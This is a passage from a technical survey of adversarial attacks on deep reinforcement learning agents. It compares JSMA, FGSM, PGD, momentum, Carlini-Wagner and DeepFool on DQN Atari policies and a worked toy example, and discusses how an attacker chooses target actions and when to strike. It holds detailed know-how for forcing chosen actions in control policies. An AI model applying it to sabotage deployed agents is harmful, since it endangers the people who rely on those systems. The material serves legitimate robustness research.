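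The opposite error is also possible. If changing a pixel raises the target's Q-value by 1 and the preferred action's by 2, and lowers a third action's by 4, then β is −2 and the pixel gets a score of 2, even though the change puts the target further behind the preferred action.

Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) identified this problem in classifiers in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*. JSMA's conditions, when applied to logits (the scores that enter the softmax), do not guarantee that the target's probability rises. They therefore multiply the derivative of each non-target class by that class's probability, so that improbable classes have little effect. A second variant also favours pixels that are far from their maximum, because an already bright pixel has little room to change.

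For a DQN at a softmax temperature of 1, these weights can be nearly equal, as they can for FGSM, and the correction then has very little effect. A simpler method would rank pixels by how much they raise the target action's Q-value relative to the preferred action's, though a third action could still overtake both.

Papernot and colleagues used the logits in their main experiments and reported that this gave better results. They told Carlini and Wagner that they had switched to probabilities when attacking networks protected by defensive distillation, so the name JSMA covers two different attacks. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) compared the two on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each image, Wiyatno and Xu counted only the easiest target class.

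| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs changed, using probabilities | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Inputs changed, using logits | 52.0 | 45.1 | 42.2 |
| Success on distilled networks, using probabilities | 0.1% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| Success on distilled networks, using logits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows are for undefended networks, where both versions always succeeded. The logit version needed nearly three times as many changes, probably because its score ignores which other class is currently highest. Defensive distillation retrains the network so that its probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1, which makes their derivatives nearly zero. A softmax over Q-values at a very low temperature has the same effect. The attacker can avoid this problem by ranking pixels by their effect on the logarithm of the target's probability, which gives the same order without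 the near-zero derivatives.

### What a full pair search costs

Behzadan and Munir gave their DQN four frames of 80 by 80 pixels, or 25,600 input numbers. The number of pairs is

$$\frac{25{,}600 \times 25{,}599}{2} = 327{,}667{,}200$$

An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs, about a thousandth as many as the Pong input. The attacker must also repeat the search in every round. Changing 1% of the Pong input, which is 256 numbers, takes 128 rounds and about 42 billion scores. The derivatives take little computation by comparison, because two backward passes through the network give α and β for every input, however many actions there are.

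Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second to alter each digit and considered the computation modest, but *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, describes JSMA as very slow. Combey and colleagues report that a standard implementation altered nine digits in two seconds on a laptop with two processor cores, or about 0.22 seconds each. At that speed, the laptop could not have altered even a digit-sized input in the 0.125 seconds between Pong frames.

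An attacker of a policy can avoid the pair search altogether by using probabilities. An attacker who can alter only the newest frame has 6,400 numbers to choose from and about 20 million pairs to search, a sixteenth of the full search.

### The 2017 crafting test

Behzadan and Munir tested JSMA and FGSM on a DQN that was learning to play Pong against a simple computer opponent. The agent could move up, move down or stand still. They saved copies of the network at regular intervals during training and tested each on 100 observations drawn at random from the agent's memory of past play, so every test state could occur in the game. Each observation was a pair of consecutive states, and the attacker could alter the second. The attacker had the network's weights and targeted a random action other than the one the agent would otherwise have chosen. Behzadan and Munir measured success by single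 decisions, not by points won or lost.

JSMA succeeded on all 100 observations at every stage of training. With a fixed limit on the perturbation, FGSM's success rate fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 observations of training. The agent needed about 1.5 million training iterations to win 51% of its games, so a steady decline over that period would total about 15 points.

This is direct evidence that a classifier attack can make a DQN choose a given action, but the test was fairly easy. With three actions, a random target is the network's second choice about half the time, and an untargeted attack would often produce that action anyway. The paper doesn't separate the results for second-choice and third-choice targets. Also, 100 successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3% at any one stage.

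Behzadan and Munir do not report the size of FGSM's limit, how many pixels JSMA changed, how long either method took, or whether JSMA used Q-values or probabilities. They limit every perturbation to ε in their description of the attacker but do not name the norm. JSMA normally turns its chosen pixels fully white, which would break any small limit on the change to a single pixel. It could satisfy an L0 limit, but checking this would require the number of changed pixels.

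### Why 100% is not enough

JSMA's success rate depends largely on how many inputs the experimenter lets it change. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) shows this on an image classifier, using ten source images and every wrong label as a target. The last column converts each limit to the size of the Pong input.

| Limit on changed inputs | JSMA success on the classifier | Same share of the Pong input |
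|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 256 numbers |
| 2% | 58% | 512 |
| 3% | 81% | 768 |
| 4% | 86% | 1,024 |
| 5% | 89% | 1,280 |

The Pong test could fall anywhere on a scale like this. A perfect success rate would show a serious vulnerability if the attack changed 20 numbers, but if it changed 3,000, it would show little more than that the agent acts differently when given a different picture.

The missing pixel counts also affect the comparison with FGSM. One possible reason for FGSM's decline is that the trained network needed larger perturbations, perhaps because its preferences had become stronger. JSMA would have handled the same change by altering more pixels, and its success rate would have stayed at 100%. The result therefore does not show that JSMA was unaffected by training, because the success rate would not reflect an increase in the number of pixels altered. Plotting FGSM's success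 rate and JSMA's pixel count over training would have settled this.

JSMA may not find the smallest possible perturbation, because it is a greedy search that takes the best pair of inputs at each round and never reverses a choice. Finding the true minimum might require checking combinations, and there are about 3 × 10<sup>37</sup> ways to choose ten inputs out of 25,600. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead starts with a perturbation that may alter many inputs, then repeatedly removes the changes that matter least. Combey and colleagues describe it as needing fewer changes than JSMA but far more time. Their own JSMA variants ran more than 50 times faster than the L0 attack on CIFAR-10.

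There is also a trade-off between changing few pixels and keeping the changes small. Wiyatno and Xu ran an untargeted variant of JSMA on MNIST that changed pixels in steps of 0.1, up to a limit of 0.5 per pixel, instead of changing them fully from 0 to 1. The average number of changed pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5, while the Euclidean length of the perturbation fell from 3.04 to 1.71. Calling a perturbation "minimal" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whether the term refers to the number of changed pixels or the size of the change.

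### One pixel on an Atari screen

In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) limited the attacker to between one and ten pixels and attacked policies for six Atari games. The policies were trained with DQN and three algorithms that produce action probabilities (PPO2, A2C and ACKTR). The attacker cannot see the weights, but can submit altered states to the policy and read its output.

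Without gradients, the attacker uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with ten random candidates, each of which specifies the position and new brightness of the pixels to change. It keeps the best, combines and mutates them, and stops as soon as one works or after 400 trials. For a policy that always takes its most probable action, *o*, a candidate works if it makes this quantity positive:

$$\max_{j \neq o} p_j(s+\delta) - p_o(s+\delta)$$

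The attack is untargeted because any change in the agent's chosen action counts as success. It also perturbs only frames on which the policy is confident, as measured by the entropy of its action probabilities.

| Game and victim | Pixels per attacked frame | Frames attacked | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, all four algorithms | 1 | those with below-average entropy | fell by more than 50% |
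| Breakout, DQN | 1 | about 6 of 535 | 224 to 13.7 |
| Qbert, DQN | 2 | those with below-average entropy | 10,000 to 0 |

In most of the games, changing four pixels was enough to ruin the policy almost completely. The rules of Breakout partly explain the result there. The player has five lives and loses one each time the paddle misses the ball, so six well-timed mistakes can nearly end a game. It is still surprising that a single pixel could cause those mistakes, because the attack chose frames on which the policy was confident, and these should be the hardest to change.

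Qu and colleagues describe one pixel as about 0.01% of the state, which is one pixel in a single 84 × 84 frame. The policy takes four such frames as input, but Qu and colleagues define a pixel by its row and column without saying which frame it belongs to. If the change applies to all four frames, it alters four input numbers, three of them in frames the agent has already received.

They also found that the pixel that worked on one attacked frame often helped with the next. Starting the search from that pixel greatly reduced the number of trials, and sometimes it worked again immediately. A fixed dot on the screen might therefore affect several decisions in a row, although they tested this on only four frames per game.

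A small change to the formula would make the attack targeted. The attacker would maximise the target action's probability minus the highest probability among the other actions, and any positive value would mean success. It is unclear whether changing one pixel, or even ten, could then produce a chosen action. With one pixel there are 84 × 84 × 256, or about 1.8 million, possible changes, and only some of those that stop the agent from choosing its preferred action will make it choose the target. The low returns in Breakout do not show whether the agent can be steered to a chosen action, because any wrong movement at a critical moment loses the ball.

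Some recent work on sparse attacks does not study few-pixel attacks on reinforcement learning agents. *RLGPA* (2026) uses a reinforcement learning agent to reduce the number of pixels changed in attacks on an image classifier. In *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, a "sparse" attack perturbs every *n*-th frame and may change any number of pixels in it.

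## Iterative and minimum-distance attacks

FGSM computes one gradient and takes a single step of the largest allowed size. Hussenot and colleagues found that this could not make a DQN copy another agent's actions, but that attacks taking several smaller steps could under the same limits. A victim small enough to solve by hand shows why, and also shows that extra steps do not help if the attacker uses the wrong loss.

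### A victim with two inputs

Suppose the victim's state has only two numbers, both of them zero, and the attacker changes them by $d_1$ and $d_2$. The victim has three actions, with these Q-values:

$$Q_{\text{up}} = 1 \qquad Q_{\text{stay}} = 0.8 + 5d_1 \qquad Q_{\text{down}} = 0.6 + 3d_1 + d_2$$

Without an attack, the victim moves up, but the attacker wants it to move down. Raising $d_1$ helps "down" but helps "stay" more, while raising $d_2$ slowly helps "down" alone.

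The loss for "down" falls when either input rises, so FGSM raises both by ε. "Stay" then has a Q-value of 0.8 + 5ε and "down" has 0.6 + 4ε. Any ε above 0.04 changes the action to "stay". "Down" overtakes "up" at ε = 0.1, but "stay" is already at 1.3 by then. The gap between "stay" and "down" grows with ε, so no step size produces "down".

Carlini and Wagner found the same thing in image classifiers. For each image, they searched for the smallest ε at which targeted FGSM worked, and counted a failure only if none worked. With randomly chosen target classes, FGSM failed on 58% of handwritten digits, 49% of small CIFAR-10 photographs and 98% of ImageNet photographs. Repeating small FGSM steps never failed on the digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, and failed on 1% of the ImageNet ones.

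To get "down", the attacker has to satisfy two conditions at once:

$$3d_1 + d_2 > 0.4 \;\;\text{(beats up)} \qquad\qquad d_2 - 2d_1 > 0.2 \;\;\text{(beats stay)}$$

The smallest L-infinity perturbation that satisfies both is just above 0.28, near the point (0.04, 0.28). Forcing a chosen action therefore takes a perturbation seven times as large as changing the action at all. This ratio is specific to the example, but large ratios occur in real networks too. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 perturbation of 0.32 to produce any wrong class, 0.96 for a random one and 2.22 for the hardest of 100 sampled classes.

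### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after every small step. In its targeted form, with $J_t$ the loss for the target action, the update is

$$s_0 = s + \text{random noise} \qquad\qquad s_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(s_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J_t(s_k))\big)$$

The clip function moves any input number that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. For images, the attack also clips to the valid pixel range. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) distinguishes PGD from iterative FGSM (I-FGSM), which starts from the unperturbed input and sets the step size α to ε divided by the number of steps. I-FGSM therefore always stays within ε of the original input, while PGD needs clipping because its random start and freely chosen α can take it past that limit. Many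 papers use the two names interchangeably.

PGD is a fixed-budget method. It respects ε but makes no attempt to use less of it.

Give the attacker of the toy victim a budget of 0.3, which is enough. PGD pushes $d_2$ up to 0.3, because that always lowers the loss. The value of $d_1$ is harder to get right. With $d_2$ at 0.3, "down" wins only if $d_1$ lies between 0.033 and 0.05. The cross-entropy loss is lowest where

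$$Q_{\text{stay}} - Q_{\text{up}} = T \ln 1.5, \quad\text{which gives}\quad d_1 \approx 0.04 + 0.081\,T$$

At a temperature of 1, PGD with small steps settles at $d_1$ = 0.121. There, "stay" has a Q-value of 1.41 and "down" has 1.26, so the attack fails. At a temperature of 0.1, it settles at $d_1$ = 0.048, where "down" has the higher Q-value by 0.004. The attack works only if the temperature is below about 0.12.

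More steps would not make the attack succeed at a temperature of 1. In this example the loss has a single minimum, which PGD finds, but at that minimum the victim stays still. Cross-entropy loss falls as the target's softmax probability rises, and at a high temperature the attacker can raise that probability by widening the gap between "down" and "up", even as "stay" rises above both.

A margin loss avoids this, because it compares the target only with its strongest rival:

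$$f(s) = \max_{a \neq t} Q_a(s) - Q_t(s)$$

It is negative exactly when the victim takes the target action. In the example, it is lowest within the budget at $d_1$ = 0.04, where "up" and "stay" tie at 1 and "down" exceeds them by 0.02. Minimizing cross-entropy gets closer to this point as the temperature falls.

The step size also matters. With steps of 0.075, a quarter of the budget, and a start at zero, $d_1$ alternates between 0 and 0.075 under the margin loss and always jumps over the range where the attack works. A random start shifts both values, and about one start in five puts one of them inside the range. The attack then succeeds if the attacker keeps the best state it passes through. Steps of 0.01 solve the problem without relying on a random start, but it takes 30 of them to use the whole budget.

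### Adding momentum

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient with a running total of past gradients. The targeted version of their method, MI-FGSM, is

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla J_t(s_k)}{\lVert \nabla J_t(s_k) \rVert_1} \qquad\qquad s_{k+1} = s_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})$$

The decay factor μ sets how much earlier gradients count, and at μ = 0 the method becomes I-FGSM. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm keeps a single large gradient from dominating the total. Any other iterative attack can use momentum in the same way.

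Momentum is meant to carry the search past small bumps in the loss and keep its direction steady. A Nesterov version, NI-FGSM, first takes a small step along the accumulated direction and computes the gradient there. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) describes this as helping the attack look ahead.

Dong and colleagues mainly wanted perturbations that would also fool networks other than the one used to compute them. In their untargeted tests, I-FGSM already had a success rate of 98.6% to 100% on the networks that supplied the gradients, so momentum could barely improve it. In one test on a network that the attacker had not used, I-FGSM succeeded 22.8% of the time, plain FGSM 28.2% and MI-FGSM 48.8%.

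Momentum can hurt when reaching the target action requires a precise perturbation. On the toy victim, with the margin loss, μ = 1 and ten steps of 0.03, plain iterative steps keep $d_1$ between 0.03 and 0.06 once it reaches that range. With momentum, $d_1$ overshoots to 0.12, swings back to −0.03 and finishes at 0, where the victim still chooses "up". The steps are too coarse for either version to succeed, but with momentum $d_1$ is further from the right value for much of the run. Only measurements can show whether real policies are more like a bumpy surface or a narrow ridge.

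### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD treats the budget as given. The Carlini-Wagner attack tries to find the smallest perturbation that works, by adding the size of the perturbation to the quantity it minimises. Applied to a DQN, the L2 version is

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{a \neq t} Q_a(s+\delta) - Q_t(s+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The distance term pulls δ towards zero, the margin loss pulls it towards the target action, and the constant *c* sets the balance between them. If *c* is too small, the attack stops before it reaches the target. If *c* is too large, the first steps follow whichever direction lowers the margin loss fastest, and the final perturbation is larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest *c* that succeeds, rerunning the whole optimisation for each value. They also write each pixel as ½(tanh *w* + 1)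 and optimise *w*, which can take any value while the pixel stays between 0 and 1.

In the toy example, the right *c* is 0.56. At *c* = 0.2, the attack stops at (0.04, 0.1), where "down" has a Q-value of only 0.82 and "up" and "stay" both have 1. At *c* = 0.56, it reaches (0.04, 0.28), where all three Q-values equal 1.

A three-way tie is of little use to an attacker, so κ sets the amount by which the target action must win. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, warns that with κ = 0 any slight further change to the input may undo the attack. Setting κ = 0.02 moves the result to (0.04, 0.3), the same point that PGD found with a margin loss and a budget of 0.3. For a DQN, κ is measured in expected reward, so a value that suits one game may be far too large or small in another. The search over *c*, by contrast, adjusts to the reward scale automatically.

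Carlini and Wagner chose this margin loss after comparing seven losses on digits and small photographs. The results for digits with random targets include three that bear on policies:

| Loss | Success | Average L2 size when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
| Margin between logits | 100% | 3.47 |

The margin between probabilities gives a smaller average perturbation only because the average leaves out the harder cases, where the attack failed. Carlini and Wagner attribute the problem with some probability-based losses to the gradient, which is tiny at the original image and grows exponentially on the way to the target, so no single *c* works throughout the attack. Q-values correspond to logits here, so an attacker of a DQN can use them directly in the margin loss, with no softmax and no temperature to choose.

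The search takes a lot of computation. When comparing losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of *c* with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image, although 1,000 steps usually got close to the final result. The attack may still stop at a local minimum, so they suggest running it from several random starting points near the original image.

They also built an L-infinity version. Penalising only the largest change works badly, because the optimiser shrinks the change to one pixel while the change to another grows. Their version instead penalises every change above a threshold τ, and lowers τ by 10% each time all the changes are below it.

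Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, restated the attack for Q-values and used it on several Atari games. The perturbations changed the agent's action while altering every pixel by less than 1/255, even when the agents had been trained to resist such attacks. Korkmaz describes the method as aiming at a target action, but the formula only requires the action to differ from the original, so these results are untargeted. Changes below 1/255 are smaller than one grey level, so rounding to 8 bits would remove them, as it would those of Huang and colleagues.

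### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, also look for the smallest perturbation, but they do without a constant to tune. Their method treats the network as linear around the current input and works out the distance to the boundary where each other output would tie with the original one. It then steps straight to the nearest boundary. For a policy whose original action is *a*\*, the choice of boundary and the step are

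$$b = \arg\min_{a \neq a^*} \frac{|Q_a - Q_{a^*}|}{\lVert \nabla Q_a - \nabla Q_{a^*} \rVert_2} \qquad\qquad \delta = \frac{|Q_b - Q_{a^*}|}{\lVert \nabla Q_b - \nabla Q_{a^*} \rVert_2^2}\,(\nabla Q_b - \nabla Q_{a^*})$$

A real network is not linear, so the method repeats the computation at each new point until the output changes. It then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to cross the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the procedure is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

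In the toy example, the boundary with "stay" is 0.04 away and the boundary with "down" is 0.126 away. DeepFool raises $d_1$ by 0.0408 and stops, so the victim stays still. This is only slightly more than the smallest change that alters the action, but the attacker wanted "down". The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attacks, states that DeepFool cannot be used with a chosen target class.

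An obvious change is to step each time towards the boundary between the target and whichever action currently leads. In the example, the first step goes to (0.12, 0.04), where "stay" leads, the second to (−0.04, 0.12), where "up" leads, and the third to (0.08, 0.16). Every two steps halve the distance to (0.04, 0.28), so the method converges to that point. This convergence relies on the Q-values being linear, and the modified method is no longer the published one.

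DeepFool is still useful for measuring how small a perturbation can make a policy change its action, whatever the new action is. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, its average perturbation was about 0.2% of the length of the image vector, while FGSM needed 4.7% to fool the network on 90% of images. DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image, compared with 80 for FGSM.

### The example side by side

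Finally, at a temperature of 1, a version of the previous section's saliency attack that changes one input at a time picks $d_2$, which raises the target's probability faster than $d_1$ does. The attack needs to raise $d_2$ by just over 0.4.

| Method | What it limits or minimises | Final ($d_1$, $d_2$) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 0.3 | respects the budget | (0.3, 0.3) | stay |
| PGD, cross-entropy, *T* = 1, budget 0.3 | respects the budget | (0.121, 0.3) | stay |
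| PGD, cross-entropy, *T* = 0.1, budget 0.3 | respects the budget | (0.048, 0.3) | down, by 0.004 |
| PGD, margin loss, budget 0.3 | respects the budget | (0.04, 0.3) | down, by 0.02 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | minimises the L2 size | just past (0.04, 0.28) | down |
| DeepFool | minimises the L2 size, any new action | (0.041, 0) | stay |
| Saliency attack, *T* = 1 | keeps the number of changed inputs low | (0, just over 0.4) | down |

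Carlini-Wagner and the saliency attack both produce the target action with a perturbation that is minimal by some measure. The point (0.04, 0.28) is the smallest solution in the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms, but it changes two inputs. The saliency attack changes only one input, which is the L0 minimum, but the change exceeds a budget of 0.3.

The best temperature also differs between methods. At 0.1, the temperature that made PGD work, JSMA selects $d_1$ first. If it raises that input to the maximum of 1, as it normally would, "stay" rises to 5.8. Even if $d_2$ is also raised to 1, "down" reaches only 4.6. On raw Q-values, with no softmax, JSMA gives both inputs a score of zero and changes neither.

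### Targets that no perturbation can reach

With a budget below 0.28, the toy attack fails whatever method the attacker uses. Adding twice the condition for beating "up" to three times the condition for beating "stay" cancels the $d_1$ terms and leaves $5d_2 > 1.4$, so $d_2$ must exceed 0.28.

The same trick works for any number of actions if the Q-values are linear. Give each rival action *b* a weight $\lambda_b$, with the weights positive or zero and adding up to 1. For every such set of weights, the budget must exceed

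$$\frac{\sum_b \lambda_b\,(Q_b - Q_t)}{\big\lVert \sum_b \lambda_b\,\nabla(Q_t - Q_b) \big\rVert_1}$$

Putting all the weight on one rival gives the two-action estimate from the section on FGSM, which is 0.1 for beating "up" and 0.067 for beating "stay", so both look feasible. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the bound rises to 0.28. The required budget is high because beating the two rivals requires opposite changes to $d_1$, so only changes to $d_2$ help against both.

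Some targets cannot be reached at any budget. Suppose "down" did not depend on $d_2$, so that its Q-value was 0.6 + 3$d_1$. The weighted average of the other two, 0.4 times "up" plus 0.6 times "stay", is 0.88 + 3$d_1$, which is always 0.28 higher than "down". At least one of the two must therefore also be higher, so the victim never chooses "down", even in states where it is the second choice.

Real Q-networks are nonlinear, so a larger perturbation may produce an action that no small one can. The attacker must also keep pixels within the valid range and can change only the newest frame. These limits can make a target action unreachable even if an unrestricted attack on the full stack of frames would succeed.

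A failed search does not show that a target is unreachable. On the toy victim, PGD with cross-entropy at a temperature of 1 fails both at a budget of 0.25, where no perturbation works, and at 0.3, where one does. Proving that no perturbation works requires bounding the Q-values over every input within the budget. The inequality above provides such a bound for linear Q-values.

### Success rates on Atari agents

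Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues compared most of these methods on trained DQN agents in *ACADIA*, a 2022 conference paper. They attacked every time step and chose each target action at random. PGD, FGSM and the momentum attacks used cross-entropy loss and an L-infinity budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), and the iterative attacks used a step size of a quarter of that budget. Ali and colleagues also proposed three new attacks. The best overall, miACADIA, combines MI-FGSM with a random first step.

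| Method (steps) | Pong, untargeted | Pong, targeted | BankHeist, targeted | RoadRunner, targeted | Time per targeted perturbation, Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (1) | 85% | 35% | 66% | 43% | 6 ms |
| PGD (20) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 117 ms |
| MI-FGSM (20) | 100% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 138 ms |
| miACADIA (20) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 125 ms |
| Carlini-Wagner (120) | 100% | 16% | 4% | 7% | 119 ms |
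| Carlini-Wagner (1,000) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 963 ms |

FGSM changed the action in Pong far more often than it produced the chosen one, as the toy example would suggest. Even the 35% targeted success rate overstates how well the attack works. The standard version of Pong has six actions, so a random target matches the action the victim would have taken anyway about 17% of the time. In BankHeist and RoadRunner, which have 18 actions, this happens about 6% of the time.

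Carlini-Wagner with 120 steps scored 16%, 4% and 7%, which is also about what those chance rates would give an attacker who did nothing. In Pong, the victim still averaged 20.5 out of 21 points, although 120 steps were more than enough for untargeted attacks on that game. Stopping a minimum-distance attack early can leave it with no targeted successes, because it may not yet have found a working *c* or crossed the boundary.

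Average reward would have hidden most of the difference in control between targeted FGSM and PGD. The Pong victim scored −20.7 under FGSM and −20.6 under PGD, although PGD produced the chosen action nearly three times as often. Random targets make a victim play randomly, which loses at Pong whether or not the attacker has full control.

The comparison at 1,000 steps is limited because the Carlini-Wagner attack was not held to the 8/255 budget, and Ali and colleagues report its success rate but not the size of its perturbations. The attack could have matched PGD with much less distortion, or with more.

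Ali and colleagues tested the same attacks on agents trained with RADIAL, a defence that trains the network against worst-case perturbations. Targeted PGD still succeeded 72% to 89% of the time, depending on the game. Carlini-Wagner with 1,000 steps succeeded 16%, 5% and 0% of the time, again no better than chance. They conclude that Carlini-Wagner is not robust to defences. But PGD's successes show that suitable perturbations existed for most targets, so Carlini-Wagner's search must have missed them. A badly chosen *c* or too few steps seem more likely explanations than a general flaw in minimum-distance attacks.

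### Time per frame

An attack's running time grows roughly in proportion to its number of gradient steps. Twenty steps of PGD took about 19 times as long as single-step FGSM. These times come from a cloud computer with two processors, and a graphics card would shorten them. Ali and colleagues call anything under 140 milliseconds realistic, but Behzadan and Munir's version of Pong left only 125 milliseconds between frames. In that game, PGD would barely have finished before the next frame, MI-FGSM would have finished after it, and Carlini-Wagner with 1,000 steps would have missed seven frames.

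An attacker could save time by stopping as soon as the victim's network prefers the target action. With random targets, the number of steps needed varies a lot from state to state, and some states need none because the network already prefers the target.

### A second set of measurements

*MI-RFGSM*, a manuscript by Ali, Yurkovich and Bitrick with the same lead author as the ACADIA paper, tests a nearly identical attack that combines momentum, a random first step and repeated FGSM, and uses the same name for this combination. For its DQN tests, it uses the same budget, step size and number of steps as the ACADIA paper and reports the same times for Pong, but its targeted success rates differ.

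| Method, targeted attack on Pong | ACADIA | MI-RFGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 35% | 76% |
| PGD | 100% | 82% |
| MI-FGSM | 99% | 83% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 20 steps | 16% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 1,000 steps | 100% | 97% |

Excluding the victim's own action from the list of targets would explain the drop from 16% to 0% and perhaps part of the drop for PGD, but it would not explain why FGSM's rate more than doubled. Iterative attacks beat FGSM in both sets of results, but by 65 points in one and 6 in the other. Since the two papers are not independent, they count as one uncertain measurement of how much the extra steps help.

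The evidence for momentum is also mixed. It raised the targeted success rate by about 20 percentage points on RoadRunner in ACADIA, but made almost no difference on Pong in either paper.

In the MI-RFGSM tests, momentum gave the clearest gain on Ant, a simulated walking robot whose policy outputs a list of continuous joint commands. A targeted attack succeeded if the command came within 0.1 of the target. With a budget of 0.2 on each input, adding momentum to an otherwise identical attack raised the success rate from 45.4% to 68.6%. PGD reached 42.8% and FGSM 15.8%. Carlini-Wagner nearly matched the momentum attack at 68.4%, but took 332 milliseconds per perturbation instead of 21.

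These methods do not always work when the target is a continuous action. In the ACADIA experiments, Ali and colleagues did not test targeted attacks on Walker, another simulated robot, because most of the methods, including Carlini-Wagner, could not precisely produce randomly chosen actions.

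## Choosing the target action and the moment to attack

In the experiments so far, Ali and colleagues drew the target action at random, and Hussenot and colleagues copied it from a better player. An attacker with a goal has to decide which action to induce at each step and whether the step is worth attacking. In a game with six actions, the attacker can leave the victim alone or induce one of five other actions, so 100 steps allow 6<sup>100</sup> plans, or about 6.5 × 10<sup>77</sup>. Except in very small environments, attackers need a way to choose a plan without checking every one.

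### The least preferred action and the lowest Q-value

One shortcut is to target the action that the victim rates worst. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong et al., 2017) targets the action to which the policy gives the lowest probability. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu et al., 2017) targets the action with the lowest Q-value in the current state.

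An attacker can target the action with the lowest Q-value or the one with the lowest probability under the victim's policy. For a DQN these are the same action, because a softmax keeps the Q-values in the same order. For a stochastic policy they can differ. Training pushes probability towards the best action and can leave a slightly worse action and a disastrous one both at 1%, so the lowest probability shows which action the victim avoids but not how harmful that action would be. A3C also learns a value, but it is for the state as a whole, so the attacker cannot use it to rank the actions. An attacker who wants Q-values for such a victim has to estimate them separately.

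Pattanaik and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss *J<sub>t</sub>* from the section on FGSM, with the action that has the lowest Q-value as the target *t*. One gradient step may not make the victim choose that action, so they add a search. Their attack computes the gradient once, tries several random step lengths along it, and checks which action the victim would take after each. It keeps the perturbation whose resulting action has the lowest Q-value in the true state, even if that action isn't the target.

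Pattanaik and colleagues tested this on two small control tasks, cart-pole and mountain car, where it reduced the reward more than Huang and colleagues' untargeted attack. The choice of loss cannot explain the cart-pole result, because the two losses are equivalent when there are only two actions (pushing the cart left or right). The gain must come from the rest of the procedure, most likely from checking each candidate before using it. Random noise with the same check also beat Huang and colleagues' attack on both tasks.

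### What a Q-value leaves out

A Q-value estimates the return the victim will get if it plays on undisturbed after the action. The action with the lowest Q-value is therefore the most damaging one if the Q-values are accurate and the attacker intervenes only once, but it may not be if the attacker intervenes again later.

In an invented driving task that lasts two steps, a car starts in the middle of the road. Braking there loses 5 points, while driving straight or drifting to the edge loses none. If the car drifts to the edge, on the next step it must either steer back, which loses 1 point, or leave the road, which loses 100.

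| First action | Q-value, with no attack on the second step | Return if the attacker also picks the second action |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | −5 |
| Brake | −5 | −10 |
| Drift | −1 | −100 |

An attacker who picks the action with the lowest Q-value makes the car brake twice and lose 10 points. Drifting looks almost harmless by its Q-value because the victim would normally correct it.

The right-hand column holds a different kind of value. A DQN's Q-value assumes the best next action, while the attacker needs one that assumes the worst action it can induce:

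$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad Q^{\text{att}}(s,a) = r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_\varepsilon(s')} Q^{\text{att}}(s',a')$$

Here *r* is the reward for the step, *s*′ is the next state, and *A*<sub>ε</sub>(*s*′) is the set of actions that a perturbation within the budget can produce there. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) describes a training method in which a second network learns values of this kind so the agent can prepare for an attack. To find *A*<sub>ε</sub>(*s*′), the method computes an upper and a lower bound on each Q-value over all perturbations within the budget, then keeps each action whose upper bound is higher than the lower bound of every other action.

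This test can keep actions that no perturbation within the budget can produce. For the two-input victim from the previous section, "down" passes at a budget of 0.25 with an upper bound of 1.6, although it needs a budget of at least 0.28. The resulting values may therefore overstate what an attacker can do. A defender may accept this overestimate, but an attacker who plans around an unreachable action will fail.

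Pattanaik and colleagues argue that the victim's value function contains information about the worst sequence of actions, so the attacker does not have to plan one. This is false in the driving task, where the first move of the worst sequence looks nearly safe according to the victim's Q-values. Pattanaik and colleagues also assume that training has brought the Q-values close to optimal, though they note that nobody has proved this in general for neural networks. The assumption is probably weakest for bad actions, because a well-trained agent seldom takes them and so gets little data on what follows.

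### Attacking only when it matters

Many steps in a game hardly affect the result. Lin and colleagues give an example from Pong. At step 25 the ball is far from the paddle and a perturbation changes nothing, while at step 84 a perturbation turns "up" into "down" and the agent misses the ball. They write the timing problem with a variable *b<sub>t</sub>* that is 1 if the attacker perturbs step *t* and 0 otherwise, and look for the lowest return with at most Γ attacked steps. Because this is too hard to solve directly, they use the preference gap instead:

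$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(s,a) - \min_a \pi(s,a)$$

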